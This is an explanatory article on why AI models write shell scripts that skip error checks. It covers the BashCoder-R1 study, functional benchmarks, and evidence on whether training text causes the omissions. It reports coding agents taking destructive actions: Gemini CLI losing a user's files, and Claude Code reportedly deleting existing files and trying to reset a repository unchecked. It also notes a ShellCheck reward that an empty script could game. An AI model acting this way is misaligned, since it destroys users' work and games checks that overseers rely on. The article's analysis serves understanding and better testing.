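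Yu and colleagues don't break ShellCheck's findings down by type, so the 41% of Claude's scripts that weren't clean could include many unhandled failures or mostly minor faults. In one case they describe, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a working script that counted lines by file type, but it didn't count as clean because it left out an option of the `read` command that protects backslashes.

BashBench has no score for human programmers. ShellCheck flagged at least one issue in 40% of Claude's scripts that parsed, compared with 53.5% of the scripts Dong and colleagues collected from GitHub's top shell repositories. The GitHub scripts do different jobs and may be much longer, so these figures don't show that Claude writes better scripts than people do.

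### An update script without error handling

One task Yu and colleagues describe is to write a script that updates PlexConnect, a media program, on a Mac. The script should check the program's Git repository for a new version and, if it finds one, stop the program's background service, download the update, restart the service and display the log. The prompt specifies "proper structure, error handling, comments, and best practices".

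Qwen2.5-Coder 7B returned a script that looks reasonable at first. It checks for Git, enters a directory, looks for updates and prints the log. Simplified, with SERVICE standing for the service's settings file, the update itself comes down to four commands:

```
cd /path/to/plexconnect
sudo launchctl unload SERVICE
git pull
sudo launchctl load SERVICE
```

`launchctl` starts and stops services on a Mac. The script doesn't check whether `unload`, `git pull` or `load` succeeded. If `unload` fails, Git replaces the files of a program that is still running. If the user has edited a line that the update also changes, `git pull` can stop with both versions of the line in the file, and the script then starts the broken program. If the connection drops during the download, the script restarts the old version as though the update had worked.

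Yu and colleagues list other faults. The path in the first line is a placeholder, so the script can't run as written. The model also didn't follow the prompt's instruction to set the list of directories where the shell looks for programs, and it didn't check that `launchctl` was available.

The user had asked for error handling here and still didn't get it. That fits the study by Li and colleagues, in which general reminders had little effect on Java code. But the researchers picked this script to illustrate the problem, and a small model wrote it, so it doesn't show how often models ignore such a request.

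BashCoder-R1's version lets the user set the path in a variable and checks the result of each important step. It begins with `set -euo pipefail`, which adds `-u` to the settings described earlier. With `-u`, the shell ends the script if it tries to use an unset variable. In the install snippet, this would catch a `BASE` that was never set, but not one set to an empty string.

The improved script has a weak point in how it stops the service. It runs `launchctl stop ... || true`, where `|| true` makes the line count as a success even if the command fails. This is meant to let the script continue if the service had already stopped. But the script also continues if `launchctl` lacked permission to stop the service, and Git then updates a running program, which is one of the dangers Yu and colleagues warn about. Checking afterwards whether the service was still running would distinguish the two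 cases.

Ending the script at the first error can also leave PlexConnect off. If the download fails after the service has stopped, the script exits before the restart and needs a cleanup step to start the service again.

### Training a model to avoid ShellCheck findings

BashCoder-R1 started as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and was trained in three more stages. The first, continued pretraining, used 676,524 Bash scripts, along with 300,000 samples of other code, mathematics and general text to preserve the model's broader abilities.

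The paper gives two descriptions of where the Bash scripts came from. One lists Linux manual pages, Stack Overflow, popular GitHub repositories and a forum for Unix and Linux users. The other lists only GitHub and Linux documentation, and adds that the data build on Dong and colleagues' collection. Either way, people wrote much of this material. The researchers removed near-duplicates but don't describe removing scripts that ShellCheck flagged. They also deleted all comments, including any advice to back up a file first.

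For the second stage, supervised training, the researchers prepared 12,334 examples, each with a task, reasoning and a finished script. DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the reasoning, which comes before the code and covers what might go wrong. Six professional server administrators reviewed and corrected the material. Every script had passed ShellCheck with no issues reported.

The final stage was reinforcement learning on 1,824 of the harder examples. The model made eight attempts at each task, and a program scored every attempt:

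```
reward = 0.3 * parses + 0.5 * no_findings + 0.2 * format
```

Each of the three terms is either 0 or 1. `parses` is 1 if the script has no syntax errors, `no_findings` is 1 if ShellCheck reports no problems, and `format` is 1 if at least three steps of reasoning come before the answer.

Suppose four of the eight attempts are clean and the other four each have one variable that should be quoted but isn't. If all eight have the right format, the clean attempts score 1.0 and the others score 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The average is 0.75, so training makes scripts like the clean ones more likely and scripts like the others less likely. This comparison favors quotes even if the model is never given a rule about them.

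This reward doesn't depend on whether the script does its job. A file containing only the opening line `#!/bin/bash` would get the full 1.0 if suitable reasoning came before it. BashCoder-R1's functional scores stayed high, so it didn't resort to empty scripts, likely in part because the training also penalized it for moving too far from its supervised version.

### What each training stage added

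Yu and colleagues also trained versions of the model without one or two of the stages. The table shows how much of each version's code was clean.

| Training stages | Single-line commands | Multi-line scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.21% | 26.26% |
| Supervised only | 54.46% | 53.07% |
| Continued pretraining, supervised | 66.24% | 45.25% |
| Supervised, reinforcement learning | 80.47% | 67.60% |
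| All three | 95.99% | 79.33% |

Functional scores stayed between 89% and 94% for every version, so the stages mainly changed how often ShellCheck had something to report.

Reinforcement learning worked much better after supervised training than alone. This is plausible because reinforcement learning can only favor what the model already writes sometimes. If all eight attempts at a script have a ShellCheck finding, the largest part of the reward is zero for all of them, so that part can't favor one attempt over another.

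Adding continued pretraining to supervised training raised the share of clean single-line commands by about 12 percentage points but lowered the share of clean multi-line scripts by about 8. With reinforcement learning as well, continued pretraining raised both shares, by about 16 points for commands and 12 for scripts. Yu and colleagues report that continued pretraining reduces ShellCheck findings, but don't discuss the case in which it increased them.

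The number of clean multi-line scripts fell by 14, from 95 to 81. With 179 tasks and a single result for each version, chance could account for a difference of that size. However, one would also expect a fall if the model had learned some omissions from the human-written scripts, a possibility the next section discusses.

### A clean script that still overwrites the settings

ShellCheck can find only some of the faults that happy-path bias produces. ShellCheck's *SC2164*, the page on unchecked `cd` commands, recommends adding `|| exit`, which ends the script if `cd` fails. Here is the install snippet with that one correction and the usual opening line:

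```
#!/bin/bash
mkdir notes
cd notes || exit
git clone REPO_URL .
cp config.example config
createdb notes
```

ShellCheck's standard checks find nothing wrong with this script. A second run still replaces the user's edited `config`, because the `cd` succeeds and the copy goes ahead. In BashCoder-R1's training, this script would have earned the full reward for robustness.

ShellCheck's coverage is narrow even for error handling. Its standard checks include a warning for an unchecked `cd` but none for an unchecked `git pull`, the most damaging omission in the PlexConnect script. Yu and colleagues use that omission to motivate their work, but their measure would miss it, even though they describe a script without ShellCheck findings as having no unchecked exit codes on critical commands.

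The warning about `cd` also disappears if `set -e` appears anywhere in the script, even though the shell ignores that setting in some functions. A script can therefore avoid the warning and still keep running in the wrong directory after `cd` fails.

Some further checks are off by default. ShellCheck's *Optional* describes them as "more subjective rather than more comprehensive" and notes that they may conflict with one another. One suggests adding a default branch to a `case` statement, which chooses between actions according to a value. Without that branch, the statement does nothing with a value the script's author didn't expect. Turning on every optional check would catch a few more omissions but also add many findings that are matters of taste.

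Existence checks can depend on assumptions about the machine. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example script that deletes every file in a directory except those open in the text editor Vim. For each file, the script looks for the hidden swap file that Vim normally creates beside a file while someone is editing it. But users can configure Vim to keep its swap files in another directory. The script would then find no swap files and delete the documents the user was working on.

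### New directories and a shared yardstick

BashBench's functional tests don't make up for what ShellCheck misses. Each test runs in a new temporary directory to protect the researchers' files. If a task needs other files or programs, the test creates stand-ins for them. In the PlexConnect task, for example, a small program could replace `launchctl` and report success each time.

The tests check the function the task requested, and most requests don't mention existing settings or failed commands. The corrected install script would probably pass these tests, because a new directory has no `config` to overwrite. A test could put an edited settings file in the directory first, or make the substitute program fail.

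Gyawali and colleagues explain that this difficulty is common to shell scripts because much of what a script does happens outside it, in files and other programs. Its author therefore has to judge whether it will still work when those have changed. A functional test in a temporary directory covers one starting state, usually the most convenient one.

A separate problem is that Yu and colleagues used ShellCheck both to train their model and to grade it, so the improvement from 45.25% to 79.33% for multi-line scripts after reinforcement learning shows that the model learned to satisfy ShellCheck. How much safer the scripts became depends on how closely ShellCheck's findings match the failures users would run into. The researchers acknowledge that ShellCheck can't detect failures that depend on the environment and appear only when the script runs.

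The human evaluation depends less on ShellCheck. Six reviewers rated the reasoning for 100 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. They rated BashCoder-R1's treatment of robustness as good or excellent in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For multi-line scripts, the figures were 74% and 44%.

These ratings suggest that BashCoder-R1's reasoning covers more of the things that can go wrong. But the reviewers rated only the reasoning, and a script can mishandle a problem that the reasoning mentions. In the PlexConnect case, the reasoning included the possibility that the service had already stopped, but the resulting `|| true` also hid other failures.

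### Agents that set up software

A coding agent can run a command and read the result before choosing the next one, which gives it an advantage over a model that writes a whole script at once. It could check whether a directory exists before creating it, as a careful reader of a tutorial would. However, benchmarks for setting up software mostly measure whether the project works at the end.

*BootstrapAgent* reports results on 212 software projects from three such benchmarks, and compares them with HerAgent, the strongest earlier system.

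| Benchmark | HerAgent | BootstrapAgent |
|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 41 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Installamatic | 34 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Repo2Run | 104 of 122 | 117 of 122 |
| Total | 179 of 212 (84.4%) | 197 of 212 (92.9%) |

BootstrapAgent first collects setup information from a project's README, dependency list and automated testing scripts. The README alone is often not enough, because many READMEs explain how to use a program but not how to set it up for development. BootstrapAgent then writes three scripts: `setup.sh` installs what the project needs, `doctor.sh` runs diagnostic checks that change nothing, and `verify.sh` runs a small build or test.

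If a script fails, the agent reads the error and makes a limited correction. It can keep using the same container during these repairs, which saves time. But all three scripts must succeed in a fresh container before the system accepts the result, so a setup can't pass only because an earlier attempt left a package behind.

The system protects well against some kinds of happy-path code. It rejects scripts that hide a failed command. It also compares each repair with the original plan, so the agent can't pass by replacing a real test with a command that only prints a version number. A developer who uses these scripts is therefore more likely to find out when an installation step has failed.

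The benchmark gives an agent no credit for protecting existing files. If `setup.sh` contains `cp config.example config`, the copy succeeds in every fresh container, and a version that first checks for `config` gets the same score. The benchmark doesn't directly reward assuming a fresh system, but the extra check takes tokens and could introduce an error. Developers who trained or adjusted an agent to maximize this score would have no reason to keep the check.

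The diagnostic checks would run too late to protect the file. The prescribed order is setup, diagnostics, then verification, so `doctor.sh` would run only after `setup.sh` had replaced the file.

Repairs in a container that the agent has already used might expose some faults, such as a second `mkdir` that fails because the directory already exists. But, as in the tests of Chef and Puppet scripts, the container has no user edits.

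The problem matters in practice because the scripts are meant to be reused. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used 25.9% fewer tokens and 22.3% less build time with them. This gives developers a reason to keep the scripts in their projects, where an agent may later run them in a copy that someone has worked on for months. Benchmark designers could test this case by editing a settings file after the first setup, running `setup.sh` again and checking that the edit is still there.

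### The Gemini CLI file loss

An incident from July 2025 became a widely cited example of an agent that didn't check its own work. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta, who isn't a developer, asked it to rename its working folder and move the files in it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

The agent could not rename the folder it was running in, so it issued a `mkdir` command to create a new folder next to the old one, followed by `move` commands for the contents. Gupta then looked for the new folder on the desktop and couldn't find it. According to a Mashable story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files, Then Just Admits 'I Have Failed You'*, the agent searched several times before telling Gupta that the files were lost.

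In Gupta's explanation, a `mkdir` command first failed without the agent noticing. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. If the agent gave every file the same destination, each would have replaced the one before it, leaving only the last. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) presents this sequence as fact and identifies the main fault as the failure to check that `mkdir` had worked.

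The details of the incident are uncertain. In a Hacker News discussion of it, copied on frontpage, readers quoted Gupta's statement that AI had helped write the analysis and that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands involved. One reader pointed out that the `move` command normally refuses to move several files to a single file name. Another argued that overwriting would have left one file with the new folder's name, but that the recorded output showed no such file. A third thought that the new folder might have existed all along and that the agent had looked for it in the wrong place.

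The agent's own account isn't conclusive. The agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", but a language model generates such explanations from the text of the session, and they can be wrong like any other output. The agent also wrote that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If that was true, it could send files to a place where it could not check that they had arrived.

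All the published accounts are based on Gupta's report. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* therefore treats the loss as an allegation, and links to what it calls a purported record of the session. It is reasonable to believe that Gupta's files went missing after the agent ran its commands. `mkdir` probably failed, but this is unconfirmed, and how the files disappeared is still unknown.

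If Gupta's account is right, the agent left out error handling. The incident wouldn't be an example of the fresh-system assumption, because the problem was caused by a missing folder, not one that already existed. A single case can't show how often agents do this, and nothing in it links the agent's behavior to tutorials in its training data.

### One character that prevents the loss

Whatever happened on Gupta's computer, the mechanism that Gupta described is real on Linux when a script moves files one at a time:

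```
#!/bin/bash
for f in *; do
    mv "$f" ../archive
done
```

Suppose the current directory holds three ordinary files and `../archive` doesn't exist. The first `mv` renames a file to `../archive`, and the next two each overwrite it. Every command returns zero, so neither `set -e` nor a test of the exit code would stop the loop. ShellCheck's standard checks report nothing because the variable is quoted and the script contains no `cd`.

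Adding a slash to the destination, as in `../archive/`, fixes the problem because `mv` then fails unless the destination is a directory. Moving all the files in one command also helps, since `mv` fails when given several files and a destination that isn't a directory.

An agent could also list the destination before moving anything. Gupta's case suggests that this check is most useful after a command the agent expects to succeed. An agent that has just run `mkdir` has an obvious reason to believe that the directory exists, as does a tutorial writer who puts `cd notes` right after `mkdir notes`.

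### Looking first and still deleting

An agent can check which files exist and still make the wrong decision. In the same discussion on frontpage, one programmer described giving Claude Code a list of tasks, some already finished. The agent started on a finished task, deleted the files in its directory and wrote new ones. When the programmer asked why, it replied that it had seen files there and deleted them. Another user reported that Claude had tried to reset a repository to an earlier state without first checking whether all the recent changes were its own.

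These are unverified stories from people who chose to comment, and Claude's explanation of its own actions is no more reliable than Gemini's. They still suggest that a test of agents should record what an agent does after it finds existing files. Like a script, an agent can stop, skip the files or overwrite them, and a test that recorded only whether the agent had looked would count the deletion as careful behavior. A better test would start the agent on a machine with an edited settings file or unsaved work, then examine what was left.

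Users can prevent some of these losses by approving each command before it runs. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code has settings that require the user's permission for certain actions, but some programmers let the agent make more decisions on its own, partly to save time. Those programmers lose the protection that DigitalOcean hoped to preserve by telling tutorial authors to leave the `apt` prompt in place. Approval also works only if the user can recognize a dangerous command, and Gupta said he didn't know how the Windows commands worked.

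Gyawali and colleagues propose a different protection, which doesn't require anyone to spot the mistake beforehand. In their design, a shell that takes requests in ordinary language would save the old version of every file that a command changes or deletes. The user could continue working with the new files and restore the old ones much later. The shell would also list everything each command had changed, including a replaced `config`, even though `cp` had returned zero.

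The design has acknowledged limits. Restoring an old file can cause conflicts if later commands relied on the newer version, and a shell can't take back a request it has already sent to another computer. But saved copies would be enough to recover the overwritten settings and the files lost in a series of moves, even if the model had left out every check.

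## Whether the training text causes the omissions

Programmers who find missing checks in generated code often blame the tutorials in the model's training data. *AI-pedagogical-bias*, a practitioner's note on recurring faults in AI-written Python, argues that training text contains more tutorials, Stack Overflow answers and README examples than code built to run unattended. It says that a model copies the more common style and "does not reliably distinguish" a teaching example from server code.

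One of the note's six examples is `requests.get(url)`, a Python call that fetches a web page. Without a time limit, the call can wait forever for a server that never answers. This hardly matters in a lesson, because the learner will notice and stop the program, but nobody will be there to stop a program that runs overnight. Another example is using `assert` to validate input, since Python skips `assert` statements in optimized mode. Some of the six are only matters of style, such as a comment on every line.

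Other practitioners similarly complain that a model can't tell code simplified for brevity from code meant for production. A human reader of a tutorial usually knows that the author has left things out, even without being told. But the note contains no measurements of training data, so its explanation of the cause is a hypothesis.

The argument also combines the claim that example text has few checks with the claim that models follow this text even when the user wants production code. A little arithmetic helps to separate them.

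### The argument as a weighted average

Suppose that a model has learned from only two kinds of text, tutorials and production code. At a point where a check would be useful, the chance that the model writes one is roughly:

```
chance = tutorial weight * tutorial check rate
       + production weight * production check rate
```

The weights add up to 1 and describe how closely the prompt resembles each kind of text. In an invented example, the prompt looks 70% like a tutorial and 30% like production code. If tutorials include the check 5% of the time and production code includes it 40% of the time, the chance that the model includes it is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.155, or 15.5%.

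The tutorial weight can be 70% even if tutorials make up a much smaller share of the training data. Suppose they make up 10% of the text, and wording like the user's is 21 times as common in them as in production code. The tutorial weight is then (0.1 × 21) / (0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.70. A short request in plain English for a self-contained script could easily have this effect, because tutorials and forum answers often pair such requests with code.

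How often the check appears also depends on how the model selects each continuation. If it picks continuations in proportion to their probability, 15.5% of its programs have the check. Many systems use a setting called temperature to favor likely continuations more strongly. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which cuts the 15.5% to about 3.3%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely continuation, cuts it to zero, even though 15.5% of the relevant text includes the check.

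Removing the tutorials would not fix this. Programmers in this example wrote the check in 40% of cases in production code. Because that is less than half, a model trained only on production code would still omit the check every time under greedy decoding. A model that writes fewer checks than people do is therefore not, by itself, evidence that tutorials caused the omissions.

Real models are more complicated, since a check takes several tokens to write and post-training changes the probabilities. But researchers could still test the formula's predictions by comparing a model's omissions with its training data, one function at a time. In the draft of the ExampleCheck study, most forum posts left out a suitable check for `HashMap.get`, but few did so for `Iterator.next`. The formula predicts that a model that had learned only from those posts and used greedy decoding would nearly always omit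 the first check and include the second.

Li and colleagues found that "if" often ranked second or third where a condition was missing. That is consistent with this account, although "if" may rank just as highly where no condition belongs.

### What the training text contains

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is true even of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download but whose training data haven't been published. The best information comes from open collections of training data.

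The Stack v2 was the largest open collection of code when it came out. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), it draws on the Software Heritage archive of public source code and has 67.5 terabytes of raw data. Cleaning and sampling reduced this to a training set of about 3 terabytes, or more than 900 billion tokens. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that the collection includes GitHub issues, proposed code changes, notebooks and code documentation as well as repositories.

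DeepSeek-Coder's 2 trillion training tokens were roughly 87% code, 10% English text and 3% Chinese articles, according to its developers' figures as reported in *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025). The English text came from Markdown files on GitHub, the usual format for READMEs, and from Stack Exchange, which includes Stack Overflow.

Explanatory text is therefore a small part of this mix, but the 87% isn't all production code. Public repositories also hold coursework, sample projects and code that people typed while following a tutorial. None of these descriptions gives the share of such code, so they aren't enough to estimate the tutorial weight in the formula.

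### Filters that favor educational code

Some developers deliberately select code that resembles teaching material. An early example is *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). GPT-4 rated about 100,000 Python samples from The Stack and Stack Overflow for their "educational value for a student" learning basic concepts. A simpler program learned to predict these ratings so it could score a collection of more than 35 million samples.

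Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, applied a similar filter to 15 programming languages to build the Stack-Edu dataset. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, scored samples of each language from 0 to 5. The prompt awards one point each, in this order, for any valid code, practical concepts, well-structured code suitable for teaching, self-contained code that resembles "a school exercise, a tutorial, or a Python course section", and outstanding teaching material with step-by-step explanations. None of the five criteria mentions error handling or input checks.

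For most languages, the researchers kept files that scored at least 3. A file can reach that score without resembling a tutorial, because the resemblance counts only toward the fourth point. But *IMU-1* (2026), a later project that trained small models, kept only Python files scoring above 3.75, and later above 4.1, so the fourth point matters much more there.

The table shows how much text the Stack-Edu filter kept.

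| Language | Before (billion tokens) | After (billion tokens) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 80.4 | 14.0 | 17% |
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43% |
| Shell | 4.17 | 3.13 | 75% |
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 92% |

The filter for educational value favored code that resembles a tutorial, but it removed most of the Markdown. Markdown's share of the collection fell from about 18% to roughly 10%, which reduced the share of README-style text. The filter kept three quarters of the shell scripts, which limits how much it could have changed that part of the collection.

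It is unclear whether such filters make happy-path code more common. Someone writing a self-contained exercise has little reason to check for existing files or a running database, but filtering for well-structured code might also remove careless scripts that lack these checks. Ben Allal and colleagues judged the filter by whether models solved more programming problems. For Python, the score rose from 20.7 to 25.6 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems with tests. They didn't count checks in the code before and after filtering, and no published count appears to exist.

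The count would be fairly easy to make. For shell scripts, a researcher could run ShellCheck on samples from both versions and compare the share of `cd` commands without a check. For Java, they could use ExampleCheck's rules. The comparison would show how the filter changes the text, but not how those changes affect a model.

### Training the same model on flawed and cleaned code

Improta and colleagues came closest to testing the causal claim, by training the same model twice and changing only the data. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller dataset. This dataset had 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, and the model learned to write each function from its description and first line.

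The researchers used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known patterns without running it, to look for flaws. Its 686 rules flagged 4.98% of the training functions, and another 0.84% had syntax errors. The researchers removed both groups and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the remaining 4.2 million functions. Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 new functions.

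| Result | Trained on all the code | Trained on cleaned code |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a Semgrep finding | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51% | 50% |
| Best-practice findings (approximate) | 18,400 | 4,600 |
| Correctness findings (approximate) | 1,900 | 1,300 |

Training on the cleaned data cut the share of flawed functions by more than half and barely changed the HumanEval score. Because both copies started from the same model, the difference is good evidence that flaws in the training text affect the output.

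Some of the flaws were missing checks. The best-practice rules flag network requests whose status code the program doesn't check and requests without a time limit, the fault in the practitioner's note. One correctness rule flags a program that runs another command without testing whether it succeeded, much like the unchecked `cd`. Best-practice findings fell by about 75% and correctness findings by about 32%, as shown in the last two rows of the table, which are calculated from the published percentages. But both categories also cover other faults. The most common best-practice finding in the training set was a file opened without specifying its text encoding, which has little to do with the happy path.

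Most of the fall in total findings came from maintainability faults, mainly method names without the parentheses needed to call them and pointless `if` statements. The first copy of the model often wrote both, although they were rare in the fine-tuning code. They may come from DeepSeek-Coder's earlier training or from the model's own mistakes, so a fault in the output doesn't always have an obvious source in the latest training data.

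The experiment has the same weakness as BashCoder-R1's, because Semgrep both cleaned the data and graded the results. The researchers read 400 of Semgrep's findings and judged 97.75% of them correct, so false alarms aren't a serious problem. But the second copy could have lowered its count by making fewer network requests, and the figures don't show whether it set more time limits.

The experiment also provides little evidence about tutorials. All the functions came from public repositories, and the changes affected fine-tuning, not pretraining. The results therefore show that a model can pick up flaws from code in general.

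Improta and colleagues describe a study by Siddiq and colleagues (2022) that found quality problems in 39% to 97% of the functions in three training datasets, far above the 4.98% that Semgrep flagged. The difference is largely because Siddiq and colleagues used Pylint, a Python style checker whose most frequent warnings were about indentation and long lines. Their high figures therefore don't mean that most training code lacks checks. Siddiq and colleagues also didn't test whether cleaner data would lead to better output.

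In the other study, Cotroneo and colleagues (2024) added vulnerable functions to small fine-tuning sets. The models wrote vulnerable code more often as the number of these functions increased. So models can learn a fault from a few hundred examples, but examples chosen by an attacker may have a stronger effect than omissions scattered through millions of files.

### Cleaning up code smells

Researchers have also studied code smells, which are signs of poor design in programs that may still work. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that the smells in generated code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and inferred that smells in the training data cause the ones in generated code. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because some tasks may lead to long or tangled code whether a person or a model writes it.

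In an experiment reported in *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite the Python functions in CodeSearchNet, a popular dataset of code from GitHub, and removed 91.6% of the code smells. Fine-tuning on the rewritten code reduced smells in the output by 79.6% for DeepSeek-V2 and 83.1% for Qwen-Coder.

This is further evidence that models pick up habits from their data, but most of those habits were not missing checks. About two thirds of the smells in the ten most common categories were names that broke Python's conventions. The second largest category was code with complicated logic, such as deep nesting or many branches. Since a defensive check usually adds a branch, cleaning this smell out of a dataset might even remove some checks.

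### Rewriting the pretraining code

Fujii and colleagues changed code on a much larger scale, and for pretraining. They built a dataset called SwallowCode from Python files in The Stack v2. They first discarded files that had syntax errors or scored below 7 out of 10 on Pylint, then used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the rest in two stages.

The prompt for the first stage lists ten criteria, including whether the code has appropriate error handling "where necessary". The second prompt calls for efficient, self-contained code without redundant operations and tells the model to make overly simple code "more educational and useful", but it doesn't mention error handling. The second stage could therefore remove checks added in the first, either as redundant or because a self-contained example no longer needs them.

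To test each step, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code, and varied only the code between runs. The first rewriting stage raised scores by 7 to 9 points on HumanEval and HumanEval+, a version with more thorough tests. The second stage added another 5 to 6 points. The final dataset beat Stack-Edu by 17.0 points on HumanEval and 16.1 on HumanEval+.

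These scores measure whether programs give the right results, not whether they include more checks. But the experiment accidentally showed that pretraining text can change how a model writes code. The first stage renamed functions to follow Python's usual style, with lowercase words separated by underscores. After training on this code, the model scored about 10 points lower on MBPP, another set of programming problems. Fujii and colleagues traced the drop to function names. MBPP's tests call functions by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, so a test fails if the model writes `is_power_of_two` instead.

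The model had learned a style so firmly that it interfered with the task. This makes it more plausible that models also learn from pretraining text to leave out checks. But naming is an easier habit to learn, since nearly every function has a name and only some need a particular check.

Developers of open models already use both methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose developers scored code with the Stack-Edu classifiers and used SwallowCode's two rewriting stages to produce 18.8 billion tokens of Python. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten text can reflect the preferences of the model that wrote it. If Llama 3.3 tends to leave out a check, a model trained on the code it rewrites may learn to do the same.

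### Tracing omissions to their source

Another way to test the causal claim would be to trace a particular output back to the documents behind it. This works best when a model copies something distinctive, such as a comment or password that may match a training file. A missing check leaves no text to search for. Copying also seems to be uncommon, as Improta and colleagues cite research in which models rarely reproduced training code word for word. The causal claim could still be true, because a model can learn to omit checks without memorizing any one tutorial.

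*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and recorded 101 reported links between problems in training data and problems in generated code. Of these, 61 concerned correctness. Only two concerned validation, exception handling or similar checks in the training code.

One of these two papers found that generated code was at least as robust as human code in 94.2% of the cases examined, and suggested that models had learned good input-checking styles from their data. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that 43.1% of outputs had fewer conditions than the human version, but the two results may be compatible because the 94.2% includes ties, and two functions without any checks would presumably tie. The training-data explanation is more troubling, because researchers can credit the data when generated code has checks and blame it when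 it doesn't, so the explanation needs a separate test.

In the other paper, researchers removed empty exception handlers from training data and reported that models then wrote tests that covered more boundary cases and found more bugs. But they also cleaned the data in other ways, and they evaluated generated tests, not programs. He and colleagues conclude that researchers still need ways to trace outputs to their sources, and experiments that change one property of the data at a time.

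### Working code as the source

A model could learn the same omissions from production code, since GitHub programs often lack `finally` blocks and shell scripts often leave `cd` unchecked. The practitioner's note attributes missing time limits to tutorials, but they were also among the five most common best-practice faults in the repository code that Improta and colleagues studied.

Some evidence suggests that tutorials and examples do contribute to the omissions. Developers add conditions to some of the Stack Overflow examples they reuse, and the human-written functions in Li and colleagues' study had more conditions than the generated ones. But that study used greedy decoding, which can produce such a gap even in a model trained only on production code.

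BashCoder-R1's extra pretraining on human-written scripts had mixed effects, so it doesn't settle the matter. Tutorials and production code probably both contribute, and the available experiments can't separate their effects. If production code is a major source, removing tutorials would do little to fix the problem and would take away explanations that are useful for other reasons.

### Prompts that leave out the machine's state

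A model may also leave out a check because nothing in the request suggests it is needed. GPT-5 Mini usually restored missing checks when it had tests that required them, which supports this explanation.

Less specific information helps much less. Written usage rules had little effect on RobustAPI, and a general request for validation had little effect in Li and colleagues' study. The models in that study also received code from the surrounding project, so the prompt looked like production work, but they still wrote fewer conditions than the original developers. This would be expected if prompts do little to shift the weights toward production code, or if greedy decoding hides the shift.

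The prompt explains some omissions better than others. A function's first line usually shows that an input could be null, so a programmer can add a null check without knowing anything about the user's computer. A request for an installation script doesn't show that the user has spent a month editing `config`. But a careful programmer who doesn't know whether the file exists would check, so a vague prompt doesn't fully excuse overwriting it.

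### Tests that reward only function

Developers often judge a model by whether its programs pass tests, and such tests do little to encourage checks in the code. A developer who chose a model by its functional score on BashBench's single-line tasks would have missed large differences between models in how many commands passed ShellCheck.

Post-training can also change how often omissions appear without any change to the pretraining text, as BashCoder-R1's rewards for clean scripts did. An omission in a finished model's output therefore doesn't prove that its pretraining data was at fault. Even if tutorials taught the habit, later training may have left it in place.

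Rewards can't explain Improta and colleagues' main result, though, because neither copy of their model received any reward during the experiment. Both learned by predicting the code in their datasets, so the difference between 5.85% and 2.16% came from the data.

### Small models and weak skills

Much of the evidence comes from small or old models, which may omit checks because they are bad at programming. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for example, wrote far fewer clean scripts than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

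Skill doesn't fully explain the omissions, however. GPT-4 broke RobustAPI's rules more often than GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues' two copies had the same number of parameters and nearly the same HumanEval score, yet one produced flawed functions more than twice as often. A stronger model may be better at recognizing when a user wants production code, which would change the weights in the formula, but it would still have to learn from text or later training that production code should include the check.

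### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would continue pretraining four copies of one model, keeping the amount of text and the tasks it covers the same. The first copy would train on the original text, the second on a version with suitable checks added to the tutorials, the third on a version with checks added to the production code, and the fourth on a version with checks added to both.

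Returning to the invented numbers, suppose the rewriting raises the check rate from 5% to 40% in tutorials and from 40% to 80% in production code. The formula predicts these results:

| Text with added checks | Chance of a check | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | No check |
| Tutorials only | 40% | No check |
| Production code only | 27.5% | No check |
| Both | 52% | Check |

With greedy decoding, the first three copies would behave identically, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that changing only the tutorials had no effect. To avoid this, they would need to sample many answers to each prompt or record the probabilities directly.

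Part of this work needs no new training, because Fujii and colleagues have published the models from each step of their experiment. These include one trained on the code as it was before the first rewriting stage and one trained on the code after it. The rewriting instructions for that stage included error handling, so a researcher could give both models the same tasks and count the error checks each one writes. The comparison wouldn't separate the effect of tutorials from that of production code, and the rewriting changed many other things, but it would show whether pretraining on code rewritten this way leads a model to write more checks.

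## When models add too much error handling

Programmers who use recent models often complain that the models add too much error handling, wrapping simple operations in try/catch blocks and returning made-up values when something fails. In an October post, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, wrote that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception.

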